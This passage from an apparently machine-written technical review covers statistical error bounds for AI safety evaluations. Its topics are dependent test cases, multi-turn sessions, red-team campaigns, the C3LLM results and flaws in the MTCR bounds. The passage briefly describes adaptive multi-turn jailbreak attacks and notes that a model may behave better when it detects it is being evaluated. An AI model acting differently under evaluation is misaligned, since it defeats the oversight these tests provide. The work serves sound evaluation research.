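# Generalisation guarantees for AI evaluations with dependent or sequential test data

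## What an evaluation guarantee says and where it uses independence

Evaluating an AI system means running it on a finite number of test cases, scoring each result, and using the scores to estimate how the system would behave on untested cases. A test case can be one prompt, one turn of a conversation, or a complete session from a fresh start. In safety evaluation, the score usually marks a failure, such as a model explaining how to make a nerve agent or a monitoring program missing an attempt to copy secret files. The estimate needs an error bound because failures are often rare and the test set is tiny compared with the traffic a deployed system handles.

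The standard bounds, which date from 1934 and 1963, assume that cases are independent, meaning that the results on some cases carry no information about the results on the others. Test sets for AI systems often break this assumption. Fifty prompts may come from one template, and the tenth turn of a conversation depends on the ninth. An evaluator may also have tried several versions of a system on the same cases and kept the best one, which is a separate problem.

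### The quantity to bound

Number the cases from 1 to $n$, and let $X_i = 1$ if the system fails on case $i$ and $X_i = 0$ if it does not. The observed rate is $\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i X_i$. The failure rate $p$ is the probability that the system fails on a case drawn from the target population, the distribution of cases about which the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion. The generalisation gap is the difference $\hat p - p$. Nobody can observe it, since nobody can observe $p$, but a guarantee can limit it:

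$$P\big(|\hat p - p| \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The probability here refers to the draw of the test set. With $\delta = 0.05$, if an evaluator repeated the whole procedure many times with new cases each time, the interval $\hat p \pm \varepsilon$ would contain $p$ in at least 95% of the repetitions. Statisticians call that frequency the interval's coverage.

For most benchmarks the random draw is only an assumption, because people wrote or collected the questions without random sampling. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, states the assumption explicitly, supposing that the questions came at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. The choice of population affects the width of the interval. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, separate accuracy on the fixed list of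 benchmark questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. NIST, the US standards institute, compares the two on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, in *New Report*, its announcement of that work. The intervals for the wider population are larger because they also account for chance in which questions were included in the benchmark. Some pairs of models differ significantly on the fixed list but not on the wider population. Safety claims almost always concern the population, since users will enter prompts that are not in the benchmark.

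### Two bounds for independent cases

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of independent, bounded variables can stray from its expected value. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the general form, for variables with any known bounds. For scores between 0 and 1 it becomes

$$P\big(|\hat p - p| \ge t\big) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives a half-width of $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$. For 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, this is 0.043. The cases can have different chances of failure, in which case $p$ is the average chance. The bound's weakness is that its width does not depend on the observed failure rate, so 20 failures in 1,000 cases give an interval from 0 to 6.3%.

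The Clopper–Pearson interval does better on rare failures because it uses the exact distribution of the count. If the cases are independent and each fails with probability $p$, the number of failures $K$ follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(K = k) = \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

The upper end of the 95% interval is the value of $p$ at which a count at or below the observed one has probability 2.5%. The lower end is the value at which a count at or above the observed one has probability 2.5%. For 20 failures in 1,000, the interval runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%. If the system has no failures in $n$ trials, the one-sided 95% upper limit is the solution of $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which is $p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates a limit of 0.57% for no failures on 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench set of harmful requests.

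The interval is called "exact" because it uses exact binomial calculations, but its guarantee may not hold if the binomial model is wrong. *evalci* (2026), which describes a Python library for comparing language model evaluations, lists independent binary scores among the interval's assumptions and recommends cluster-based or bootstrap methods for correlated scores.

### The step that needs independence

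The proof of Hoeffding's inequality is short. Pick any $\lambda > 0$. The observed rate exceeds $p$ by $t$ or more exactly when $e^{\lambda\sum_i (X_i - p)}$ reaches $e^{\lambda n t}$. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level. Hence

$$P(\hat p - p \ge t) \le e^{-\lambda n t}\; E\Big[\prod_{i=1}^n e^{\lambda (X_i - p)}\Big].$$

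Independence enters in the next line, which turns the expectation of a product into a product of expectations:

$$E\Big[\prod_{i=1}^n e^{\lambda (X_i - p)}\Big] = \prod_{i=1}^n E\big[e^{\lambda (X_i - p)}\big].$$

Hoeffding's lemma bounds each factor by $e^{\lambda^2 L^2/8}$, where $L$ is the length of the interval containing the variable. Here $L = 1$, so the whole bound is $e^{-\lambda n t + n\lambda^2/8}$. Setting $\lambda = 4t$ minimises this, giving $e^{-2nt^2}$. The same argument gives the same bound for the lower tail, and adding the two bounds produces the factor of 2.

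Like Hoeffding's proof, the proof for 0/1 variables in Mulzer (2018), *Five Proofs of Chernoff's Bound with Applications*, needs the product step, but it keeps the exact value of each factor, $pe^\lambda + 1 - p$. This gives a sharper bound, $e^{-nD}$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a coin with failure probability $p + t$ and one with probability $p$. The difference is large when failures are rare. For a system with a true failure rate of 1%, Hoeffding's one-sided bound on the probability that 1,000 independent cases show a failure rate of 3% or more is 0.45, while Mulzer's is about two in a million.

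Suppose ten of the cases are copies and the system gives the same answer every time. Their ten factors multiply to $e^{10\lambda(X - p)}$, where $10(X - p)$ has range 10. The exponent in Hoeffding's lemma grows with the square of the range, so these ten cases contribute $100\lambda^2/8$, while ten independent ones would contribute $10\lambda^2/8$. If the whole test set consists of such groups, $n$ in the final bound is replaced by the number of groups.

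### How correlation changes the width

The variance of the observed rate shows the same effect without exponentials:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{n^2}\Big[\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(X_i) + \sum_{i \ne j} \mathrm{Cov}(X_i, X_j)\Big].$$

For independent cases, the second sum is zero and the variance is $p(1-p)/n$. The usual interval, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, includes only the first sum. If the covariances add up to a positive number, the true variance is larger and the interval is too narrow.

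Suppose 1,000 test cases are really 100 independent cases, each appearing ten times. Each case then has covariance $p(1-p)$ with each of its nine duplicates, so the bracket is ten times as large as for independent cases and the variance is $p(1-p)/100$. The valid 95% Hoeffding half-width is 0.136, compared with 0.043 for 1,000 independent cases. If an evaluator overlooks the duplicates and reports ±0.043, and the true failure rate is one half, the interval contains the true rate in about 63% of repetitions rather than the claimed 95%. With 1,000 independent cases, it would contain the true rate in about 99%, because Hoeffding's inequality is conservative.

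Questions in real test sets can be almost as redundant as copies. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generates about 45 questions from each rule, and scores on questions from the same rule correlate at about 0.9. *DiagnosticIQ* estimates that the full question set has the precision of roughly 130 independent questions. When it compared models by rule, none of the four closest pairs of leading models differed significantly. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions in 588 clusters, and Miller found that the true standard error was about three times the naive one.

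Repeated sampling has the same effect. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) scored 8,830 responses for flattery, but they answer only 350 prompts, with about 25 responses to each, so the audit contains at most 350 independently drawn prompts. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) reports that 256 samples per problem can carry only as much information as about two independent observations, in which case the naive interval, which treats all the samples as independent, is about eleven times too narrow. The design effect is the ratio of the true variance to the naive one, and estimating it takes some care.

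Zero covariance between cases is not enough for Hoeffding's inequality. The product step in its proof involves all $n$ cases at once, and cases can be uncorrelated in pairs yet dependent as a group. The variance formula involves only pairs, so it still supports Chebyshev's inequality, a looser bound whose 95% half-width for 1,000 cases is at most 0.071.

Covariances can also be negative. Suppose the system fails on 10% of the requests in one half of the target population and on 90% in the other half. A simple random draw of 1,000 may include 530 of the hard requests. A stratified draw takes exactly 500 from each half, which removes this source of variation. After a shuffle, any two stratified cases have a slightly negative covariance, because a hard request in one position leaves fewer for the others. The covariance is only $-0.16/999$ per pair, but the 999,000 ordered pairs together reduce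 the variance of the measured failure rate from 0.25/1,000 to 0.09/1,000. The usual interval is then 1.67 times as wide as it needs to be.

*Rank-Reliable Teacher-Guided Fitness Approximation for Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (2026) gives a general proof that sampling each stratum in proportion to its size never produces a larger variance than a simple random sample of the same total size. The variance of a single score equals the average variance within the strata plus the variance between their means, and proportional sampling removes the second term, which cannot be negative. The gain depends on how much the stratum means differ. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) reports a moderate gain in estimating the mean human score in the PERSUADE corpus of student essays. The variance was 2.55 times that of full human scoring under simple random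 sampling and 1.93 times under proportional stratification. An evaluator who ignores stratification uses more test cases than necessary but keeps the promised coverage.

### Dependence between the system and the test data

Copied cases increase the random error in $\hat p$ but do not bias it. The expected value of $\hat p$ is $p$ as long as each case comes from the target population and the evaluator fixed the system beforehand, however strongly the cases depend on one another. If the test data influenced the system or the choice of system, the score is biased even when the cases are independent of one another.

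Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a system on 1,000 independent cases, every version has a true failure rate of 10%, and their errors are unrelated. Each version's observed rate is an unbiased estimate of its true rate, but the lowest of the 20 averages a little over 8%. A developer who keeps that version and quotes its score reports an improvement that does not exist. Dependence between cases makes this selection bias worse. If the 1,000 cases are ten copies each of 100 independent cases, the observed rates vary more and the lowest averages about 5%.

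Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) measured this bias on real models in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Fine-tuning produces a series of saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, and the developer keeps one. Over 75 training runs, they split the evaluation items in half many times, picked the checkpoint with the best accuracy on one half, and compared it with the final checkpoint on both halves. The picked checkpoint beat the final one by 1.33 percentage points on the items used to pick it and by 0.05 on the unseen items. They then tried picking the checkpoint that agreed most often with the other checkpoints, which doesn't require the correct answers. This still produced a gap of 0.31 points, so selecting without the correct answers does not fully remove the bias.

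Choosing among prompts can bias an estimate even if the model never changes. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) describes researchers who try several prompts on a labelled dataset and report the score of the best one. That estimate is too favourable because the winning prompt probably benefited from luck. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) finds a matching pattern among embedding models, which turn texts into vectors. Most have reported benchmark scores above the median for a range of plausible prompts. This pattern is only suggestive, because a developer who simply wrote a better prompt would also report a score above the median.

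In practice, the system being tested can also come to depend on the test data when test questions leak into training data, when developers patch the failures that a test exposed and then rerun the test, or when teams set a monitor's alarm threshold on the logs they later use to score the monitor. Test cases can depend on one another when they share templates or documents, or when they are translations, repeated samples or successive turns of a session. In a long stream of interactions, this dependence may fade as the interactions get further apart, a property called mixing.

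Copied test cases and selection bias need separate remedies. Counting 100 independent units instead of 1,000 cases corrects the interval for copied data but not the selection bias. A fresh test set drawn after the developer has made the choice removes the selection bias, but if it also consists of copies, an interval that treats the copies as independent is still too narrow. When fresh data are unavailable, the evaluator has to limit how much the choice could have revealed about the test data, and mutual information is one way to measure that.

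### Zero failures on the wrong distribution

All of these bounds apply only to the distribution that supplied the test cases, even if sampling is perfectly independent and however large the sample is. Kaur gives the following argument. Let $Q$ be the distribution of test cases, $P$ the distribution in deployment, and $h(x) = 1$ if the system fails on case $x$. Zero failures on $n$ draws from $Q$ put an upper limit on $E_Q[h]$, the failure rate under $Q$. Suppose the system fails on every case in some region $A$ and nowhere else. $Q(A)$ can be close to zero while $P(A)$ is close to one. If $Q(A)$ is one in a million, a test of 1,000 cases finds no failures 99.9% of the time, yet the system may still fail on nearly every request in deployment.

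To rule this out, we need an assumption that links the two distributions, for example that no kind of case is more than $w$ times as common in deployment as in testing. Then $E_P[h] \le w\,E_Q[h]$, and the 0.57% limit from 520 clean prompts becomes 5.7% for $w = 10$. For $w = 200$, the limit is useless because it exceeds 100%.

Kaur also compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use. Requests from deliberate attackers could be much more similar to the benchmark prompts, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of such requests that would test this. A similarity score also does not give a value for $w$, which is infinite if users send even one kind of request that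 the benchmark omits.

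## Multi-turn sessions: choosing what counts as one trial

Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 conversations with a chatbot, each ten turns long, and scores every answer. In the bounds from the previous section, the evaluator could set $n$ to 1,000 or 10,000. The right value is the number of independent units, meaning the smallest parts of the test data that the evaluator sampled independently of one another. In conversational testing, the unit is usually the whole session, which would make $n$ 1,000 here.

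### Independent sessions, dependent turns

Turns depend on one another because the model reads the whole conversation so far before it answers. If it gave half of a harmful answer at turn 4, that text is part of its input at turn 5. Sessions have no such link if each starts with an empty context and the evaluator draws the user's behaviour from the same fixed distribution. The simulated user may react to the model's answers, as long as the rule for reacting is fixed beforehand and nothing carries over between sessions.

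Let $Z_j$ be the full transcript of session $j$, and let $f$ be the scoring rule, so that $X_j = f(Z_j)$ equals 1 if the session fails. If the transcripts are independent, so are the scores, because each score depends on only one transcript. This is true even when turns within a transcript depend on each other. Hoeffding's inequality and the Clopper–Pearson interval therefore hold with $n$ equal to the number of sessions, however long the sessions are.

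Sessions stop being independent if the chatbot has a memory feature that carries facts between them, or if the attacking program stores prompts that worked and reuses them. Sessions that share a scenario are also related, which the next section covers. Less obviously, sessions may be dependent if agents can see one another. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, ran 84,540 episodes in which an agent had up to 20 chances to take a small reward instead of waiting for a larger one. In half of the conditions, each agent saw a summary of what its peers had recently done. The summaries hardly changed the average rate of giving in, but 5% of the agents that gave in under those conditions cited their peers' behaviour as the reason. Episodes can be correlated within a group even if the average stays the same, so the safe choice is to count each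 group as one trial.

Learning theorists call data of this kind multi-trajectory data, meaning independent sequences of dependent observations. According to *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization* (2025), treating each trajectory as one data point gives an effective sample size equal to the number of trajectories. The paper also lists human dialogue among the processes that do not mix, so an evaluator cannot assume that turns 1 and 50 of one session count as two trials just because they are far apart.

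### Failure rates per turn, per session and per scenario

The choice of unit also changes what the evaluation measures. Suppose an evaluator writes 20 scenarios, each describing a goal that a hostile user might pursue, and runs 50 ten-turn sessions on each. In five scenarios, ten sessions fail, and each failed session contains two bad answers. The other 15 scenarios produce no bad answers. The failure rate is then 1% per turn (100 of 10,000), 5% per session (50 of 1,000) and 25% per scenario (5 of 20), if a scenario fails when any of its sessions does.

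The per-scenario rate matters most against a persistent attacker, who can open a new session after every refusal. This rate also depends on how many sessions the evaluator runs. If the system fails 20% of sessions in the five weak scenarios, three sessions per scenario would have only a 49% chance of exposing each weakness, and the expected per-scenario rate would be 12%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, warn against comparing attack success rates that combine attempts in different ways. A rate from one attempt per goal and a rate from the best of many attempts estimate different quantities, so the system with the higher rate is not necessarily less safe.

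In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) measured how far apart the rates can be. They wrote 500 three-turn scenarios in which a seriously ill user announces a plan to self-treat and asks for medication advice, and ran them on eight models. Overall, 47.5% of answers were unsafe: 26.4% at the first turn, 63.0% at the second and 53.1% at the third. At least one answer was unsafe in 71.6% of sessions. Scoring only the last answer would miss many of these failures, because 495 of the 2,521 sessions with an unsafe answer at turn 2 had a safe one at turn 3, after the user had received the unsafe advice.

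If the three turns were independent, 87% of sessions would contain an unsafe answer. The true figure is lower because unsafe answers cluster in the same sessions. Some of this clustering comes from pooling safer and less safe models, but it also appears within a single model. If Grok 4.3's turns were independent, its turn rates would put an unsafe answer in 44% of sessions, but the measured rate was 36%.

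An evaluator who wants the per-turn rate can still build a valid interval from sessions. Let $Y_j$ be the fraction of failed turns in session $j$. The $Y_j$ are independent numbers between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to their average. With 1,000 sessions, the 95% half-width is 0.043, the same as for any 1,000 independent cases. Treating 10,000 dependent turns as independent would wrongly give 0.014.

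An interval that uses the standard deviation of the $Y_j$ adapts to the dependence between turns within a session, so the evaluator doesn't need to know that dependence in advance. At a per-turn failure rate of 10% in 1,000 ten-turn sessions, the standard error is about 0.003 if the turns are independent and 0.009 if each session fails on all its turns or none. If sessions differ in length, averaging the $Y_j$ gives every session equal weight, whereas pooling the turns gives long sessions more weight, and the report should state which average it uses.

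Some recent work already counts this way. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which trains models to resist multi-turn attacks, scores each of 3,738 test dialogues once and gives a binomial interval for each of its five test suites. For the average over the suites, it resamples groups of dialogues that share a harmful behaviour. Jamil and Schmitt resample whole scenarios, keeping all three turns and all eight models together.

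### An adaptive campaign is one trial

In red-teaming, a person or program searches for ways to make a model misbehave. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each in light of the earlier answers, has run one trial. If the model happens to resist this expert's general approach, most of the probes fail together. A second trial means running the whole campaign again from the start, with a different operator or random seed and no shared state, which rules out an operator who has read the first operator's notes.

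Counting each probe as a trial can cause a large error. Suppose five campaigns of 100 probes each find nothing. Counting 500 trials gives a 95% upper limit of 0.6%. The correct count is five, which gives an upper limit of 45% on the proportion of such campaigns that would succeed. The 0.6% does not describe a well-defined rate per probe either, because no fixed distribution generated the probes.

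Five failed campaigns can still be strong evidence that a model is acceptably safe. Kaur asks how much a result should change the odds that a model is unsafe. Suppose a campaign breaks an unsafe model with probability 0.9 and an acceptably safe one with probability 0.1. One failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by $(1-0.9)/(1-0.1) = 1/9$. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses to shift the odds as far, if the harm rates were 0.1% for an unsafe model and 0.05% for an acceptably safe one. If the campaign instead breaks an acceptably safe model 85% of the time, one failure multiplies the odds by only 2/3.

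These probabilities are illustrative, and a real evaluator has to measure them. Measuring the 0.9 requires a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their campaigns succeed against them. If the model under test behaves better when it detects an evaluation, using the reference model's success rate overstates how strong the evidence from a failed campaign is that the capability is absent.

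### C3LLM: intervals for randomly drawn conversations

*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) introduces C3LLM, a multi-turn test that fits the binomial model. C3LLM draws whole conversations at random and bounds the probability that a conversation produces a catastrophic answer.

They started with 68 scenarios from HarmBench, 28 on chemical and biological weapons and 40 on cybercrime. For each scenario, they assembled 100 queries related to the harmful goal and linked those with similar meanings to form a graph. A session is a sequence of five queries generated by a Markov process, in which the distribution of the next step depends only on the current state. The state includes the queries already used, so the process never repeats one.

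Wang and colleagues used four such distributions. One picks queries at random from the whole set and adds a jailbreak text, meant to weaken the model's refusals, to each query with probability 0.2. Two pick queries by following links in the graph. In the fourth, the adaptive distribution, the next query depends on whether the model refused the current one. This dependence does not affect the interval, because the rule for adapting is fixed and every session starts afresh.

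For each model and each specification (a combination of a scenario and a distribution), Wang and colleagues drew 50 sessions independently. GPT-4o judged every answer, and a session failed if any answer revealed the harmful target. The number of failed sessions is therefore binomial, so the Clopper–Pearson interval applies. The width of the interval depends on the number of sessions drawn and not on the number of possible sessions, which is about nine billion for ordered sequences of five different queries from a set of 100.

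They tested six models released in 2024 and 2025. The table gives 95% intervals for four of them, as percentages of sessions. Each entry runs from the median lower end to the median upper end across the scenarios in that domain.

| Model | Chemical and biological, random | Chemical and biological, adaptive | Cybercrime, random | Cybercrime, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.5–13.7 | 0.5–13.7 | 0.0–7.1 | 0.0–7.1 |
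| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–10.6 | 0.1–10.6 | 2.8–20.5 | 19.5–46.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.8–20.5 | 10.1–33.7 | 8.6–31.4 | 31.8–60.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.4–82.1 | 21.2–48.8 | 72.1–93.5 | 54.3–81.3 |

With no failures in 50 sessions, the upper limit on the failure rate is still 7.1%, so this design can reveal a high failure rate but cannot establish a very low one. The rate also depends strongly on the distribution of sessions. Claude Sonnet 4's entries for cybercrime correspond to about 9% of sessions failing with random queries and 32% with adaptive ones. These entries are summaries, and a pair of medians is not a 95% interval for the average failure rate across scenarios.

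The intervals bound the probability that GPT-4o flags a session, which equals the probability of real harm only if GPT-4o judges correctly. Wang and colleagues report no comparison with human graders. Jamil and Schmitt also used GPT-4o as their judge. In a sample of 400 medical sessions, it found an unsafe answer in 66.0%, while physicians found one in 70.5%. False flags would matter most for the safest models. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, it would flag about 5% of harmless five-turn sessions. That is two or three sessions in 50, more than Claude Sonnet 4's median count of one in the chemical and biological scenarios.

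The number of intervals is another problem, because each may miss its true value up to 5% of the time. With 68 scenarios and four distributions, there are 272 intervals per model and 1,632 for all six models, so as many as 82 misses would be consistent with the stated confidence. Wang and colleagues do not correct for this. A simple correction divides the permitted 5% error among all 1,632 intervals, so that they all hold at once with 95% confidence. The upper limit after zero failures then rises from 7.1% to about 20%. The lower limit after 42 failures in 50, which is close to DeepSeek-R1's median count for random cybercrime queries, falls from 71% to 55%. The contrast between DeepSeek-R1 and Nova Premier still holds by a wide margin, but a claim about a model's single worst scenario might not.

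The guarantee also covers only the constructed query set. Real users can send queries outside these 100, and they do not choose them by following this graph. In one scenario, changing the number of queries from 50 to 150 had only a modest effect, which suggests that the size of the set matters little, but this test does not show how queries from another source would affect the result.

Other scenarios can give very different results. Wang and colleagues ran 30 more scenarios in a third domain, other illegal activities. The median interval for gpt-oss-120b under the adaptive distribution was 0.5–13.7%, compared with 31.8–60.7% for cybercrime. A guarantee for scenarios outside the set would require drawing scenarios at random from a wider population, and the sample size would then depend on the number of scenarios.

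### From one session length to longer ones

A C3LLM session has five queries, while real conversations can run to hundreds of turns. To extrapolate, we need to know how risk develops from turn to turn. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), a study of models that abandon correct answers under pressure, uses the hazard, the probability that the first failure occurs at turn $t$ given that none has occurred before. If $h_t$ is the hazard averaged over all sessions that have survived so far, the chain rule of probability gives

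$$P(\text{no failure in } k \text{ turns}) = \prod_{t=1}^{k}(1-h_t).$$

This equation is exact even when turns are dependent. In Jamil and Schmitt's data, the hazards are about 26%, 54% and 17%, and the equation gives the measured session failure rate of 71.6%. The hazard at turn 3 is far below that turn's 53.1% rate of unsafe answers because most of those unsafe answers came in sessions that had already failed.

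Now suppose the probability of a safe answer is at least $s$ at every turn, after every possible history without a failure. Every factor in the product is then at least $s$, and

$$P(\text{no failure in } k \text{ turns}) \ge s^k.$$

This is the product bound, often written $p^k$, but $p$ is the failure rate here. With $s = 0.95$, it guarantees a safe session with probability 0.60 at 10 turns and 0.36 at 20.

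The condition must hold for every possible history, not just on average. Suppose a system never fails in the first nine turns and fails half the time at turn 10. Its average safety per turn is 0.95, from which the formula would give at least 60% safe ten-turn sessions, but only 50% are safe. Random sampling cannot establish the condition, because it only bounds average safety over histories of the kind sampled, and an attacker can look for a rare history after which the system is much weaker.

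The union bound asks for less. The probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the failure rates at the separate turns:

$$P(\text{failure within } k \text{ turns}) \le \sum_{t=1}^{k} P(\text{failure at turn } t).$$

These are ordinary averages over sessions, which an evaluator can estimate from a random sample. At a 5% failure rate per turn, the bound is 50% for ten turns and 100% for twenty, which is uninformative. When failures are rare, it is almost as tight as the product bound. At 0.1% per turn over 20 turns, it gives 2.0% and the product bound gives 1.98%. But it still requires a failure rate for each of the 20 turns, and a test that stops at turn 5 provides none for turns 6 to 20.

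Measured risk can change in either direction as a session goes on. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open-weight models against a persistent user, played by another copy of the same model. Across two harmful prompts, 85–100% of first answers were safe, compared with 38–61% of sixth answers and 15–44% of fifty-first answers. For GPT-OSS-20B on one of the prompts, the rates were 90%, 46% and 28%. If safety of at least 90% held after every conversation history, the later rates would also have been at least 90%. The decline continued even as a safety classifier rated more of the simulated user's messages harmless, which suggests that the accumulated conversation matters as well as the latest message.

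For the shorter sessions, Salmani and Lewis generated two versions of every message, so each run produced a tree of 2,048 conversations, many of which share most of their text. The number of independent samples is therefore the number of trees, ten for each model and prompt, rather than the number of conversations. The study used only two prompts, so it shows that safety can collapse over a long conversation but not how often this happens.

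Bogdanov and colleagues found that agents were most likely to take the small reward at the start. About 6% took it at the first step. If the remaining agents had kept taking it at that rate, 72% would have done so within 20 steps, but only about 17% did. One likely reason is that the experiment mixed impulsive and patient agents, and the impulsive ones dropped out early, leaving a more patient group for the later steps.

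Some conclusions carry over between session lengths without any assumption about the hazard. A session that has failed by turn 5 has also failed by turn 20, so if longer sessions begin in the same way as the tested ones, a lower limit on the failure rate at five turns is also a lower limit at twenty. Similarly, an upper limit at twenty turns also holds at five. An upper limit from short sessions does not extend to long ones, although safety claims usually need it to.

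### MTCR and the search for a better bound

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework, MTCR, intended to improve on the product bound. MTCR represents the conversation so far as a point in a space of text embeddings, part of which counts as safe. An adversary chooses each user message from those within a fixed number of character edits of a reference text. The aim is a lower bound on the probability that the conversation stays safe for $k$ turns against the best such adversary.

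Here, $s$ is the lowest probability of remaining safe after one turn, over all safe points and permitted messages. Liu and colleagues prove the product bound $s^k$ by the chain-rule argument above. They also show that this bound cannot be improved without further assumptions, because a session is safe with probability exactly $s^k$ when its turns are independent and each is safe with probability $s$. They add two kinds of structure to get a better bound.

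One is a division of the safe region into "modes", which are clusters of similar conversations. The main text defines a mode's internal safety as the worst-case probability that one turn leaves the conversation safe and in the same mode. Moves between modes have a separate transition safety. The example has 20 turns, three of which move between modes, with an internal safety of 0.98, a transition safety of 0.7 and $s = 0.9$. The new bound is $0.98^{17} \times 0.7^3 \approx 0.243$, about twice the product bound of $0.9^{20} \approx 0.122$.

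These values contradict one another under the main text's definitions. The modes cover the whole safe region, so if internal safety is at least 0.98 in every mode, every permitted message at every safe point leaves the conversation safe with probability at least 0.98. This means $s$ must be at least 0.98, not 0.9. The ordinary product bound at 20 turns is then $0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$, far above the 0.243 presented as a gain.

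Appendix B of the paper defines internal safety differently, as the worst case over messages that are "admissible" in the mode. This removes the contradiction between 0.98 and 0.9, since messages outside the admissible set may be more dangerous. But the appendix defines transition safety as a minimum over messages that cause a move, and $s$ is a minimum over a larger set that includes them. If transition safety is 0.7, $s$ is at most 0.7 and the product bound is at most $0.7^{20} \approx 0.0008$. The improvement to 0.243 is then large, but it comes from assuming that at most three of the 20 turns are moves and that all other messages are admissible. The paper's definition of robustness places neither restriction on the adversary. If every turn could be a move, the new bound would also fall to about 0.0008.

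The other addition is safety persistence. A conversation's safety margin is its distance from the unsafe region. A system has persistence $\beta$ if, from every safe point and against every permitted adversary, there is a probability of at least $\beta$ that the next point is safe and keeps at least a fixed fraction of the margin. Liu and colleagues derive the bound $\beta^k$ and present it as an improvement when $\beta > s$, which is impossible. A system is never more likely to stay safe and keep that fraction of the margin than to stay safe. This also holds in the worst case, so $\beta \le s$ and $\beta^k \le s^k$.

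Their example of persistence has the same flaw. They calculate that a session can run for five turns with at least a 0.9 probability of staying safe if $\beta = 0.98$, but for only one turn under the product bound with $s = 0.9$. However, if $\beta = 0.98$, $s$ must be at least 0.98, so the product bound also allows at least five turns.

Liu and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, using harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 sessions per setting. The adversary could change up to five characters per message. For GPT-4o at five turns, the MTCR bound was 0.55, the product bound was 0.44, and 78% of sessions stayed safe under an attack that escalates step by step. At ten turns, the figures were 0.32, 0.20 and 62%. For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat at 20 turns, they were 0.02, 0.01 and 22%.

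The bounds require worst-case values, but Liu and colleagues estimated internal safety and persistence from samples of about 100 per mode, which measure averages. This may explain why their estimated persistence for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat (0.79) is higher than $s$ (0.78), which the definitions rule out. The formula that combines modes with persistence equals the modes-only formula multiplied by $\beta$ once for every move, so it can never give a larger bound. But in their comparison of methods, they report 0.36 for the combination and 0.34 for modes alone at five turns, and the combination is also higher at 10, 15 and 20 turns.

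The gap between the bounds and the observed safety rates is weak evidence that the bounds hold, though Liu and colleagues treat it as confirmation. A lower bound for the worst attack must hold under that attack, and the attacks they tried may be much milder. For GPT-4o at five turns, a false bound of 0.70 would have passed the same check. As they acknowledge, the escalating attack also lies outside the formal guarantee, which covers only small character edits. The observed rates are also less precise than stated. With 100 sessions, a rate of 55% has a Clopper–Pearson interval of about ±10 percentage points, twice the ±5 they give as the maximum.

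The product bound has the soundest argument of the bounds in MTCR, but it requires a value of $s$ that sampling cannot supply. A developer making a claim about 20-turn sessions can avoid this problem by running 20-turn sessions. If 300 independent sessions produced no failures, the 95% upper limit on the session failure rate would be 1.0%, however strongly the turns depended on one another. The developer could then end every deployed session at turn 20 to stay within the tested range.

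## Intervals for test cases that share a template or source

Safety evaluators often write a few templates and fill each one with different details, so 100 prompts may come from only ten templates. Prompts from the same template form a cluster, as do sessions that follow the same scenario. If the evaluator drew the clusters independently, counting each cluster as one trial gives a valid interval. That interval may be much wider than necessary, because ten prompts from one template usually provide more information than one prompt. The amount of extra information depends on the correlation between scores in the same cluster.

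### The design effect

Suppose a test set has $k$ clusters of $m$ cases each, so that $n = km$. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single score, which is $p(1-p)$ for a score of 0 or 1. Cases from different clusters are independent, and any two cases from the same cluster have correlation $\rho$, so their covariance is $\rho\sigma^2$. Each of the $n$ cases has $m-1$ partners in its own cluster, and the variance formula for the observed rate becomes

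$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{n^2}\big[n\sigma^2 + n(m-1)\rho\sigma^2\big] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big].$$

The factor $1 + (m-1)\rho$ is the design effect. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, traces it to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys that sample people within neighbourhoods.

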